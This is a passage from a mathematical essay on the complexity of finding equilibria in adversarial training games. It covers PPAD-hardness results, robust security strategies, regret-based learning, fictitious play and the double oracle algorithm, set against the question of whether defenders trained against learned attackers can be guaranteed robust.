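No such term can always push the blocks apart, because a fixed-point argument shows that they must be equal at some equilibrium. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore chose the term so that any such equilibrium gives a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem, called a linear variational inequality. The problem is to find, given a matrix $D$ and a vector $c$, a point $z$ in a box where the force $-(Dz+c)$ in each coordinate is either close to zero or pushes $z$ against a wall. Every equilibrium of the game then gives either a valid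 labelling of the circuit or a solution of the inequality. Both problems encode the same End of the Line instance, so either answer solves it.

Each node also feeds other gates, which exert an unwanted pull on its blocks. The construction makes many copies of each block and gives each copy a different counter-pull, so that in some copies the two pulls nearly cancel.

The resulting payoff contains products of three variables that belong to the same side, so a team would need three members to play it. Anagnostides and colleagues reduce this to two members per team as follows:

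1. They rewrite each product of three variables as a combination of cubes, and approximate each cube by its tangent lines. Extra variables select the right tangent, which leaves only products of two variables.
2. They give each side's variables to two players. In a single action, a player picks a variable and a value for it. An extra payoff lets the opposing team profit if the two teammates encode different values.
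3. They add a hide-and-seek game in which an opponent gains by guessing which variable a player will pick. Each player must then pick all its variables about equally often, so it cannot neglect the inconvenient ones.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues independently proved the 2-versus-2 result at about the same time in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026). They also showed that the underlying optimization problem stays hard even when the payoff has a very simple formula, a sum of products of at most two variables in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

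### When a training run settles in the wrong place

The guards' success probability $p_1p_2$ is a product, so it is not linear in their joint strategy. A neural network's payoff depends on its weights in a far more complicated way, and is in general neither convex nor concave in them. The two networks may therefore have no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning no pair of weight settings at which neither network can increase its payoff by changing only its own weights.

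An example from Daskalakis's lecture *Game Theory & Machine Learning* needs only one number per player. The defender chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $y$, both between −1 and 1, and the defender loses

$$f(x,y) = (x-y)^2 .$$

The defender's best reply is always $x=y$, which brings the loss to 0. But the attacker can then move to the end of the interval farther from $x$ and raise the loss to $(1+|x|)^2$, which is at least 1. So no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. The order of moves now matters too, because the loss is 1 if the defender commits first and 0 if the attacker does.

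Mixed strategies restore the equilibrium. If the attacker picks −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the defender's average loss is $x^2+1$, so its best choice is $x=0$. Against $x=0$, the attacker cannot do better than −1 or 1, so the value of the game is 1. Mixed equilibria exist whenever the payoff is continuous and the sets of strategies are closed and bounded, but some require infinitely many strategies. For networks, a mixed strategy means keeping several sets of weights and choosing among them at random.

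Ordinary training keeps one set of weights per side and changes it in small steps. In gradient descent-ascent, the defender moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, while the attacker moves in the direction that raises it fastest. Suppose they start at $x=0$ and $y=1/2$ with a step size of 0.1. Both move up by 0.1 at every step, so the gap between them stays the same. After five steps the attacker reaches 1, the top of its range, and has to stop. The defender then closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, and the pair settles at $x=y=1$.

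At that point the defender's loss is 0 and neither gradient produces any change, so training looks completely successful. But a new attacker that picks −1 inflicts a loss of 4, the highest possible, whereas a defender at 0 would lose at most 1 against any attacker.

### The hardness of local equilibria

The pair $x=y=1$ is a local equilibrium because, to first order, neither player can improve by taking a small step. In this game every pair with $x=y$ is a local equilibrium, so reaching one guarantees the defender very little. But gradient descent-ascent can stop only at a local equilibrium, and one always exists if the payoff is smooth and the players choose from bounded convex sets.

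In 2021, Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that local equilibria are PPAD-hard to find when the players face joint constraints, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. For example, $x$ and $y$ might have to stay within 0.1 of each other. Such constraints are unusual in training, since an attacker's weights do not restrict the defender's. The proof also depends on them. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the hardness result holds even for payoffs that are concave for the maximizing player, but that when the players' constraints are independent, a local equilibrium for these payoffs can be found in polynomially many steps.

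Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) dropped the joint constraints but required a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. A game is symmetric if swapping the players' strategies flips the sign of the payoff, so that $f(x,y)=-f(y,x)$. Go is symmetric if the players draw their colours at random. Symmetric games always have a symmetric local equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete, even with an error of $1/n^c$ for any constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

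The proof is short. Take a general-sum game in which both players have the same $n$ actions, and let $R$ list the payoff of each action against each opposing action. Finding an equilibrium of such a game in which both players use the same strategy is PPAD-hard. Split $R$ into $A=(R+R^\top)/2$ and $C=(R-R^\top)/2$, so that $A+C=R$. Then let $x$ minimize and $y$ maximize

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12\, y^\top A y-\tfrac12\, x^\top A x+y^\top C x ,$$

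where $x$ and $y$ are lists of probabilities. Swapping $x$ and $y$ flips the sign of $f$, so this game is symmetric and zero-sum. The maximizer's gradient is $Ay+Cx$. When $x=y$, it equals $Rx$, the list of what each action would earn against $x$ in the original game, and the minimizer faces the same list. The pair $(x,x)$ is therefore a local equilibrium exactly when no action earns more against $x$ than $x$ itself does, which makes $x$ a symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

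Suppose both players start from the same point and update simultaneously using the same deterministic algorithm. They get the same gradients and make the same updates, so $x=y$ throughout, and any local equilibrium they reach is symmetric. Because symmetric equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, no such algorithm can guarantee convergence in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. This applies to gradient descent-ascent and several refinements designed to stop it from cycling.

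### One network in both roles

Two separate networks can easily avoid the conditions of that theorem by starting from different random weights, or by taking turns to update, as the robot and its adversary did in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues. But a single network that plays against itself can't avoid them, because it has only one set of weights, so $x=y$ regardless of how random the training is or what order the updates come in. Any local equilibrium it reaches is therefore symmetric. A training method that always reached one quickly would give a fast algorithm, possibly a randomized one, for every problem in PPAD.

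Attackers and defenders have different tasks, but the argument still applies to one network that learns both. Let $D(u,v)$ be the defender's payoff when a network with weights $u$ defends against one with weights $v$. If two networks play each role half the time, the average score of the network with weights $y$ against the one with weights $x$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[D(y,x)-D(x,y)\big],$$

which changes sign when they swap weights. The game is therefore symmetric, and every symmetric game can be written in this form. This requires the attacker's reward to be exactly the negative of the defender's, which is not always true of language-model training. It also assumes that the network uses the same weights in both roles. If it has separate weights for attacking and defending, it is really two networks, and the symmetric result says nothing new about it.

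In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that local equilibria of any kind are PPAD-hard to find when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the other player's choices. The theorem covers every algorithm, so using separate networks, different starting weights or alternating updates no longer avoids the hardness.

In May, the paper on query counts proved a hardness result without assuming that PPAD is hard. An algorithm that learns about a game only by evaluating payoffs and gradients at points it chooses, as gradient-based training does, needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is true even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between evaluations.

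A milder kind of hardness appears even when each player controls just one number. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that this case is CLS-hard and that a deterministic algorithm may need on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ evaluations to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the work by about three. That is manageable for a few digits, so the serious obstacle arises in games with many variables, and neural networks can have billions.

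### Are the games in training hard ones?

These theorems all concern the worst case, and worst-case hardness has not stopped people from training neural networks. Finding the lowest possible loss of a single network is also intractable in general, but gradient descent efficiently finds local minima, which Daskalakis notes are good enough in practice. Adversarial training might also avoid the worst case, since nobody designs training tasks to encode circuits.

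The comparison leaves out the worst-case guarantee that ordinary training has. When a single network trains, each sufficiently small gradient step lowers its loss, so the process has to slow down eventually. Even for the worst functions, gradient descent gets within ε of a stationary point, where no small step helps, in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. In a game, one player's progress undoes the other's, and no common quantity has to fall. The query bound shows that games lack this guarantee.

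Daskalakis says that in practice, when agents train against each other by gradient descent, they cycle or behave chaotically, and getting them to a good solution is a hard engineering problem. This fits the hardness results but is not good evidence that the games themselves are hard. In slides for *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Panageas describes a 2-versus-2 version of matching pennies whose equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. The standard training methods cycle even on this game, so a failed run may only mean that the developer used the wrong method.

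Smoothed analysis, the study of how algorithms perform on slightly noisy inputs, gives a better answer to the appeal to typical games. Chen and colleagues showed that a little noise probably does not make two-player general-sum games easy. To see why, suppose noise changes each payoff by at most $\delta$. Every strategy's average payoff then also changes by at most $\delta$, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the original. Finding a $1/n^c$-equilibrium is already PPAD-hard. If $2\delta$ is below $1/n^c$, an algorithm that was fast on noisy games would therefore also find such equilibria quickly in the original games.

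The same argument applies to 2-versus-2 team games, since they are also hard at inverse-polynomial error. Adding a little noise to the teams' common payoff table does not make these games easy to solve on average, unless PPAD problems have fast randomized algorithms. For a team against a single opponent, the argument applies only to exponentially small noise, because equilibria with larger errors are easy to compute.

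So hard games have hard neighbours, but this does not show that the games used in real training are among them. The noise must shrink as the game grows, and the known hard team games are enormous. The construction of Anagnostides and colleagues makes $n^{16}$ copies of each block, where $n$ is the number of unknowns in the variational inequality, and sets the permitted error below $n^{-39}$. With $n=10$, each node of the circuit needs more than $10^{17}$ variables and the error must be below $10^{-39}$. A more efficient proof might reduce these numbers, but this one does not produce a hard game small enough to train on.

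Developers can also make much larger changes to a game than adding a little noise. They can give the defending agents a shared random seed, which turns them into a single player. They can also restrict the attacker so that its payoff is concave in its own variables, for example by having it mix over a fixed list of attacks. Algorithms can then find local equilibria in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but the defender trains only against the attacks on the list.

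## The case that the defender's own problem is tractable

The hard problems described so far all require finding strategies for both sides that are good replies to each other. But a developer deploys only the defender, so it needs a defender whose worst result is as good as possible and does not have to work out how a cautious attacker would play. The solution is the robust security strategy, the mixed strategy with the highest payoff when the attacker picks the most damaging action and the payoffs turn out as badly as the defender's uncertainty set allows. If the developer can list the defender's actions and the possible attacks, standard algorithms find this strategy in polynomial time, even in games whose robust equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute.

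### Attacker and nature as one opponent

Game theorists often treat unknown payoffs as the choice of an extra player called nature. Suppose nature sides with the attacker. With nominal payoffs $M$ and a set $\mathcal{R}_1$ of possible errors, a defender with action probabilities $x$ can then be sure of

$$g(x) = \min_{y}\, \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_1} x^\top (M+R)\, y .$$

For a fixed attack strategy $y$ and error matrix $R$, the payoff is linear in $x$. The guarantee $g(x)$ is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, or dome-shaped. Maximizing $g$ is therefore a convex program, and algorithms can solve it without getting stuck at a lower peak, because any local maximum of a concave function is also its global maximum.

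Against known probabilities the attacker needs only a single action, so one constraint per attack is enough:

$$\max_{x,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_1} \sum_i (M_{ij}+R_{ij})\, x_i \ \text{ for every attack } j, \qquad x_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

The defender's problem can be solved in polynomial time, to any practical accuracy, as long as the worst errors for a given $x$ can be found quickly. When each payoff has its own range of errors, the worst case for every $x$ is the matrix $M+L$, where $L$ contains the lowest error for each payoff, so the problem becomes the ordinary linear program for a zero-sum game.

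This program does not include the attacker's uncertainty set. The hardness proof has two matrices, and the defender's security strategy depends only on the defender's own, $A$.

This derivation uses only standard robust optimization, and closely related results have been published. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) extends Aghassi and Bertsimas's theorem that a robust game with independently varying payoffs has the same equilibria as an ordinary game with one fixed payoff matrix. Jeyakumar, Li and Lee (2011) generalized von Neumann's minimax theorem to zero-sum games with several kinds of bounded uncertainty in the payoff matrix.

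### The red-and-blue game again

In the red-and-blue game, where every nominal payoff is zero, player 1's worst-case payoffs are 0 if both players choose red, −1 if both choose blue and −2 if they differ. If player 1 chooses red with probability $p$, it gets $-2(1-p)$ against red and $-1-p$ against blue. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, where both are −4/3. The strategies from the three robust equilibria all guarantee less:

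| Player 1's strategy | Against red | Against blue | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red (equilibrium) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Always blue (equilibrium) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Red with probability 2/3 (equilibrium) | −2/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| Red with probability 1/3 (security strategy) | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |

So a developer that managed to compute a robust equilibrium of this game would get a worse guarantee than a small linear program provides. The equilibrium payoffs depend on player 2 also being cautious. When both players choose red, player 2 stays with red only because it fears that a mismatch would cost it 2. If a mismatch actually costs player 1 2, an attacker that knows this switches to blue and wins 2.

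### Dynamics, teams and networks

The one-sided approach also works when the dynamics are uncertain and each state has its own uncertainty set. The developer works backwards from the last period and solves one convex program per state, assuming the transition probabilities that are worst for the defender. In the two-state version of the red-and-blue game, choosing red with probability 1/3 reaches the good state at least a sixth of the time, which again guarantees −4/3. If one unknown, such as how slippery the floor is, affects every state, treating the states separately is still safe but overcautious, because it allows the slipperiness to change from one state to the next.

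A single defender can handle a team of attackers in the same way. For a fixed $x$, some single combination of actions is the worst the team can do, so it makes no difference whether its members can coordinate. The linear program has one constraint per combination, so the defender's security strategy is easy to compute from the full payoff table, even though finding an equilibrium of the same game is CLS-complete. For a team of defenders that cannot share random choices, however, finding the best strategy is NP-hard.

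Neural networks are a more serious exception because the guarantee is concave in the probabilities of listed actions but generally not in a network's weights. Focusing on the defender can still help. In the game with loss $(x-y)^2$, where gradient descent-ascent left the defender fully exposed at $x=1$, a developer who tested each candidate against the strongest attack on it would move to the safest point, $x=0$. Finding that attack is trivial in this game but may be hard for a large network.

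### When the mutual equilibrium is easy too

For some uncertainty sets, even the mutual robust equilibrium is easy to compute. McMahan and colleagues traced the hardness to penalties that multiply the two players' strategies together. Suppose instead that player 1's penalty is a sum, $\Omega_1(x) + \Psi_1(y)$. Player 1 has no influence on $\Psi_1(y)$, so this part does not affect its best response. If player 2's penalty splits in the same way, with $\Omega_2(y)$ as the part it controls, the robust equilibria are those of a zero-sum game in which player 1 receives

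$$x^\top M y - \Omega_1(x) + \Omega_2(y) .$$

McMahan and colleagues call such uncertainty player-decomposable. They show that algorithms can solve these games in polynomial time if the penalties are quick to compute and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The result extends to Markov games with uncertain payoffs, but not to those with uncertain dynamics.

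When each payoff has a range, the penalty splits if each range's width is the sum of a number for the defender's action and a number for the attack. The simplest example is ranges of equal width. Widths would also take this form if a developer knew how well each defence works against each attack but was unsure what each defence costs and how much damage each attack does. The widths in the red-and-blue game do not take this form. If they did, the two ranges for matching colours would have the same total width as the two for different colours, but the totals are 2 and 8.

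Other uncertainty sets limit the overall size of the errors. Each column of the matrix corresponds to one attack. If the errors in each column have Euclidean norm at most $\alpha$, player 1's penalty is $\alpha\lVert x\rVert$. This does not depend on the attacker's strategy, so the set qualifies for the polynomial-time result (for player 2, the limit has to apply to each row). If the limit instead applies to the error matrix as a whole, so that the matrix stretches no vector by a factor of more than $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert$. This penalty shrinks as the attacker mixes more evenly across attacks, so the polynomial-time result does not apply.

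Theorem 4.5 of the paper covers general $p$-norms but states the wrong set of matrices. It pairs the penalty $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p$ with the set $\lVert R\rVert_{\infty\to p}\le\alpha$, which by the paper's Lemma A.3 gives a product of the two players' norms instead. The stated penalty corresponds to the set $\lVert R\rVert_{1\to p^*}\le\alpha$, in which every column has a $p^*$-norm of at most $\alpha$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$.

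The distinction between columns and the whole matrix matters only for the mutual equilibrium. Against a single attack, $\lVert y\rVert = 1$, so both Euclidean sets lead the defender to the same convex program, with the constraints

$$v \le \sum_i M_{ij}\, x_i - \alpha \lVert x\rVert .$$

In the email-and-web game with $\alpha = 1$, the defender should still guard email two thirds of the time, but its guarantee falls from −1.33 to about −2.08.

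### What entropy regularization protects against

Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, usually based on the entropy $H(x) = -\sum_i x_i \log x_i$. Entropy is zero for a player that always takes the same action and $\log n$ for one that chooses evenly among $n$ actions. McMahan and colleagues show that this kind of regularization is also a form of robustness against errors that depend on the player's own strategy.

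Suppose the worst case lowers the payoff of action $i$ by $\tau\log(n x_i)$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect. With 100 actions, an action that the player always takes loses $4.6\tau$. An action that it takes 1% of the time loses nothing, and a rarer one gains. The average loss is

$$\sum_i x_i\,\tau\log(n x_i) = \tau\log n - \tau H(x) ,$$

so maximizing the worst-case payoff is the same as maximizing the nominal payoff plus $\tau H(x)$. (The interval printed in the paper has the sign of the logarithm reversed, although the proof uses the correct one.)

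Entropy regularization therefore protects against conditions that get worse for whatever the agent does most, for example because opponents study its habits. This differs from protecting against a fixed range of payoffs, such as the damage an attack might do. KL regularization, which penalizes divergence from a given reference strategy, protects against conditions that get worse for actions the agent takes more often than the reference does. Both penalties depend only on the player's own strategy, so the regularized zero-sum game is easy to solve.

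### Learning with risk-averse players

Another line of work makes general-sum games tractable by using a different kind of equilibrium. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) studies players with two human traits. They dislike the risk created by other players' random choices, and they make mistakes, choosing better actions more often but not always. The paper proves that if both traits are strong enough, the resulting equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time in every matrix game and every Markov game with a fixed number of periods. The required strength does not depend on the payoffs.

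The proof represents risk aversion by giving each player an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces the opponents' strategy with one that is worse for the player, but incurs a penalty for departing from the real one. The payoffs appear only in the zero-sum game between each player and its own adversary, and the real opponents affect that game only through the penalty. If the penalty shrinks to zero, the adversary can choose any attack, and the player plays its security strategy, apart from its mistakes. With a larger penalty, the player protects itself mainly against opponents that behave roughly as expected. The tractable range includes the levels of risk aversion and error needed to match people's average play to within 1% in 13 two-player games.

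Later papers extend this approach to learning:

- *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) covers two-player games with no fixed end. Its algorithm learns the long-run value of actions and provably converges if the players do not give too much weight to the distant future.
- *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) weakens the requirements on risk aversion and mistakes. In its experiments, risk-averse agents also learned more stably.
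- *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) addresses games with too many states to list, by estimating values as linear functions of a limited number of features.

### The size of the program

"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff matrix, and a matrix with a column for every possible message is too large to write down. The argument that the defender's problem is tractable is therefore at its weakest for language models, because both their actions and the attacks on them are text.

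Some games have structure that shrinks the program. In a security game, a defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets, and an attacker picks one target. The Los Angeles airport, the US Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols. With 10 identical guards and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion assignments, but payoffs depend only on the probability that each target has a guard. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) explains that the defender can optimize these 100 probabilities and then sample assignments that match them. There is no equally obvious way to summarize messages. The alternative is to search for the most damaging attack on the current defender and add only the constraint for that attack, which is close to what training against a learned attacker does.

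### Choosing the uncertainty set

A robust strategy also depends on the developer's choice of uncertainty set. In the email-and-web game, suppose the loss from an attack on unguarded web could be anywhere from 2 to 4. The linear program uses the worst case, 4, so the defender guards each channel half the time and limits the average loss to 2. If the true value is 2, an attacker that picks email still inflicts an average loss of 2, which is 2/3 more than the 4/3 the defender could have achieved. If the developer ignores the uncertainty and assumes 2 when the true value is 4, the defender guards email too often and loses an average of 8/3 to attacks on web, which is also 2/3 more than necessary.

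*Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) describes a less cautious program for developers who can say how likely different payoffs are. The developer samples payoff matrices from those beliefs and maximizes the defender's guaranteed payoff, averaged across the samples. The problem is still a linear program, with one constraint for every attack in every sample. If the damage from a web attack is 2 in three of four samples and 4 in the other, the best strategy is to guard email two thirds of the time. The average loss is then 5/3, compared with 2 for guarding each channel equally. But if the true damage is 4, the loss is 8/3. Neither program protects against an attack that the developer left out of the matrix.

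### The price of caution

A security strategy can also lose more than necessary against weak attackers. In the email-and-web game, it loses 4/3 on average even to an attacker that always picks email, whereas a defender that knew this habit would guard email and lose nothing.

Partial knowledge of the attacker's aims can improve the guarantee. In the model of Kiekintveld and colleagues, the attacker observes the probability that each target has a guard and picks the target that is best for itself. The defender knows only ranges for the attacker's payoffs, so it prepares for every target that could be the attacker's best choice. That set of targets changes with the guards' probabilities, which rules out a linear program. The algorithm instead works as follows:

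1. It guesses a payoff for the defender and checks whether the guards can guarantee it.
2. For each target, it calculates how much guarding would make an attack acceptable to the defender, and how much would make the target unattractive to the attacker. It uses the smaller amount.
3. Whether a target is unattractive depends on what the attacker can be sure of getting elsewhere, so the algorithm tries each target in turn as the attacker's best guaranteed option. It adds guards where needed to keep that assumption true.
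4. If the guards suffice, it raises the guess, and otherwise it lowers it.

With $n$ targets and an error of $\varepsilon$, this takes time proportional to $n^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the defender instead has a list of possible attacker types and their probabilities, the problem is NP-hard.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker gains between 5 and 6 from unguarded email and between 1 and 2 from unguarded web. If the defender guards email just under 5/7 of the time, the attacker still does better by targeting email, and the defender loses only about 8/7, compared with 4/3 under the security strategy. But if the developer is wrong about the attacker's aims and the attacker targets web, the defender loses about 10/7, which is worse than under the security strategy.

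Using the attackers' aims to plan a defence becomes computationally hard when there are several attackers that also respond to one another. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Zhao, Trott and colleagues studied a leader that wants the best result when its followers reach the equilibrium that is worst for it. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard, even when the followers can coordinate through shared signals. Zhao and colleagues found a polynomial-time approximation for "smooth" games, in which selfish behaviour can raise the players' total cost by only a limited factor. For a standard model of traffic congestion, it finds an equilibrium at least 40% as harmful to the leader as the worst one. They also used a practical version to train a tax policy in a simulated economy. The policy raised welfare by 15%, even with taxpayers that were not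 in its training.

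## The case that approximate equilibria are enough

Most developers don't need an exact equilibrium. With payoffs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 would usually be acceptable. In ordinary zero-sum games, if developers accept an error of that size, the number of training rounds barely depends on the number of possible attacks. Accepting the error helps much less in general-sum and robust games, where the fastest known algorithm for a small fixed error takes more than polynomial time. A hypothesis about PPAD implies that no algorithm is much faster. A related, better-known hypothesis, the exponential-time hypothesis for 3-SAT, turned out to be false in October 2026.

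### Regret and the average strategy

A player's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever single action would have done best over those rounds. A learning rule is called no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does. The standard example is the multiplicative-weights update. The player gives each of its $n$ actions a weight, starting at 1, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round it works out the loss $\ell_i$, between 0 and 1, that action $i$ would have suffered against the opponent's mixed strategy, and updates

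$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Actions that would have lost more become rarer, but none disappears.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, bound the regret of this rule by tracking the total weight. They allow losses from −1 to 1. With losses from 0 to 1 the argument runs as follows:

1. The total weight starts at $n$. If the current probabilities are $p$, a round multiplies it by $\sum_i p_i e^{-\eta \ell_i}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, says that this factor is at most $e^{-\eta\, p\cdot \ell + \eta^2/8}$.
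2. After $T$ rounds, the logarithm of the total weight is therefore at most $\ln n - \eta L + \eta^2 T/8$, where $L$ is the player's total loss.
3. The total is at least the weight of the best action alone. If that action would have lost $L^*$, its weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$.
4. Comparing the two gives $L - L^* \le \ln n/\eta + \eta T/8$. With $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, the regret per round is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/2T}$.

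Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 how low regret leads to equilibrium. Let $B$ be the matrix of the defender's losses, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the mixed strategies that the defender and attacker used over the $T$ rounds. Whatever the defender lost in total, the attacker gained, so this amount cancels when the two regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$ are added:

$$\max_j\, (\bar x^\top B)_j - \min_i\, (B\bar y)_i = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}.$$

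The left side is the gap between the loss that the best attack inflicts on $\bar x$ and the loss that the best defence takes against $\bar y$. The value of the game lies between these two losses, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above the gap. Neither player can gain more than the gap by deviating, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to the gap.

If both players have $n$ actions and use multiplicative weights, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n/T}$. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.02 takes about 35,000 rounds with 1,000 actions each, and about 1.2 million with $10^{100}$ actions each, only 33 times as many. But each round would then update $10^{100}$ weights per player, so the method as it stands is infeasible for attacks written in ordinary language. Reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.002 also takes a hundred times as many rounds, because $T$ grows with the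 inverse square of the gap.

### A short list of defences against any number of attacks

The attacker doesn't actually need a list. Suppose the defender chooses among $n$ actions that a developer can write down, such as settings of a filter, and runs multiplicative weights on those. In each round, a new attacker trains against the defender's current mixture and comes within $\delta$ of the most damaging attack possible. If $v$ is the defender's loss at equilibrium, its average strategy then satisfies

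$$\max_j\, (\bar x^\top B)_j \;\le\; v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}} + \delta .$$

Each attacker does damage within $\delta$ of the worst case for the strategy it faced, and the worst-case loss of the averaged strategy $\bar x$ is no higher than the average of the individual strategies' worst-case losses. So the worst-case loss of $\bar x$ is at most $\delta$ more than the average loss during training. Low regret keeps that average close to what the best fixed defence would have lost to the same attackers. That loss is at most $v$, because for any mixture of attacks, some defence loses no more than $v$.

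The number of possible attacks does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 defences, about 8,600 rounds bring the middle term down to 0.02. This bound is probably the best argument that adversarial training works despite the hardness theorems, since the procedure closely resembles what developers already do. The argument's weak point is $\delta$, which depends on how good the learned attackers are compared with the best possible attacker. A developer can calculate the middle term before training starts, but cannot determine $\delta$ from the attackers' own results.

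### Best responses on both sides

A language model's own actions are also too numerous to list, so its developer needs a method that uses best responses for both sides. George Brown proposed the oldest such method, fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, each player chooses the best action against the opponent's average behaviour so far.

In the email-and-web game, where the equilibrium strategy guards email two thirds of the time, the training loop that responded only to the opponent's latest move cycled forever. Fictitious play also cycles, but the swings in its average strategy shrink. Suppose the defender starts by guarding email, the attacker starts with web, and both break ties by choosing email. The defender's share of rounds spent guarding email then peaks at 88% after 16 rounds, 78% after 46 and 76% after 94. At these peaks, the exploitability of the defender's average strategy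 falls from 0.42 to 0.23 and then to 0.18.

The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, keeps a short list of strategies for each player and lengthens it only when necessary:

1. Solve the restricted game in which both players can use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's solution among all strategies in the full game.
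3. Add any response that does better than the restricted solution, and repeat. If there is none, the restricted solution is an equilibrium of the full game.

Suppose the email-and-web game had 1,000 more channels, such as calendars, where an attack on an unguarded channel causes a loss of 1. If the defender's list starts with only "guard email" and the attacker's with only "attack email", double oracle adds an attack on web, then a guard on web, and then stops. The attacker already gets 4/3 on average, so it wouldn't gain by switching to an attack worth 1, and the defender wouldn't gain by guarding a calendar. The algorithm has therefore solved the 1,002-channel game using strategies for only two channels.

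Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply this scheme to games in which nobody can compute a best response exactly. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to the current mixture of opponents, and estimates the restricted payoff matrix by having stored agents play each other. With 100 stored defenders and 100 stored attackers, there are 10,000 pairings, each of which may take many games to estimate. DeepMind similarly trained a league of agents to produce AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.

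### How slow best responses can be

None of these methods has a general guarantee like that of multiplicative weights. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium, but the classical analysis guarantees only that the error shrinks like $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds when both players have $n$ actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ for any number of actions. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 with an $n$-by-$n$ game in which the error shrinks only like $t^{-1/n}$. With ten actions, cutting the error tenfold in that game takes ten billion times as many rounds.

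Their example needs an adversary to break every tie in the least helpful way, so the conjecture could still have held under ordinary tie-breaking. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved it without that assumption. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) constructed games in which fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule converges at an arbitrarily slow polynomial rate in $t$. It is still unknown whether convergence under a fixed rule can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$ on $n$-by-$n$ games, up to a constant in the exponent. Karlin's rate does hold for some simple families, including generalized rock-paper-scissors.

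Double oracle adds only new strategies, so it must stop after at most $2n$ additions if each player has $n$ strategies. This limit can be too large to help in a game with many steps, where a strategy specifies an action for every situation. An agent that faces 100 separate yes-or-no decisions has $2^{100}$ deterministic strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the algorithm can need exponentially many iterations in such games. For extensive-form games, which are written out as a tree of moves, the proof lets an adversary break ties between equally good responses or equilibria. For partially observable stochastic games, in which agents see only part of a changing state, the result holds however ties are broken.

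Using best responses more cleverly can do better, but only up to a limit. A best-response oracle is a procedure that returns the best response to any mixed strategy in a single step. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that, even with this oracle, approximating the value of an $n$-by-$n$ zero-sum game takes on the order of $\sqrt n$ steps in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also showed that an algorithm can achieve this. Without the oracle, it takes about $n$ steps. For a game with $10^{100}$ actions per player, the oracle therefore cuts the work from about $10^{100}$ steps to about $10^{50}$.

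So having perfect attackers on demand would not by itself make huge games easy to solve. This limit does not apply to the defender with 1,000 listed actions, because only the attacker's side of that game is huge. When both sides are huge, a fast method has to exploit structure in the payoffs, for example that only a few strategies matter. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that many benchmark games have this property.

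### Growing the list without losing the record

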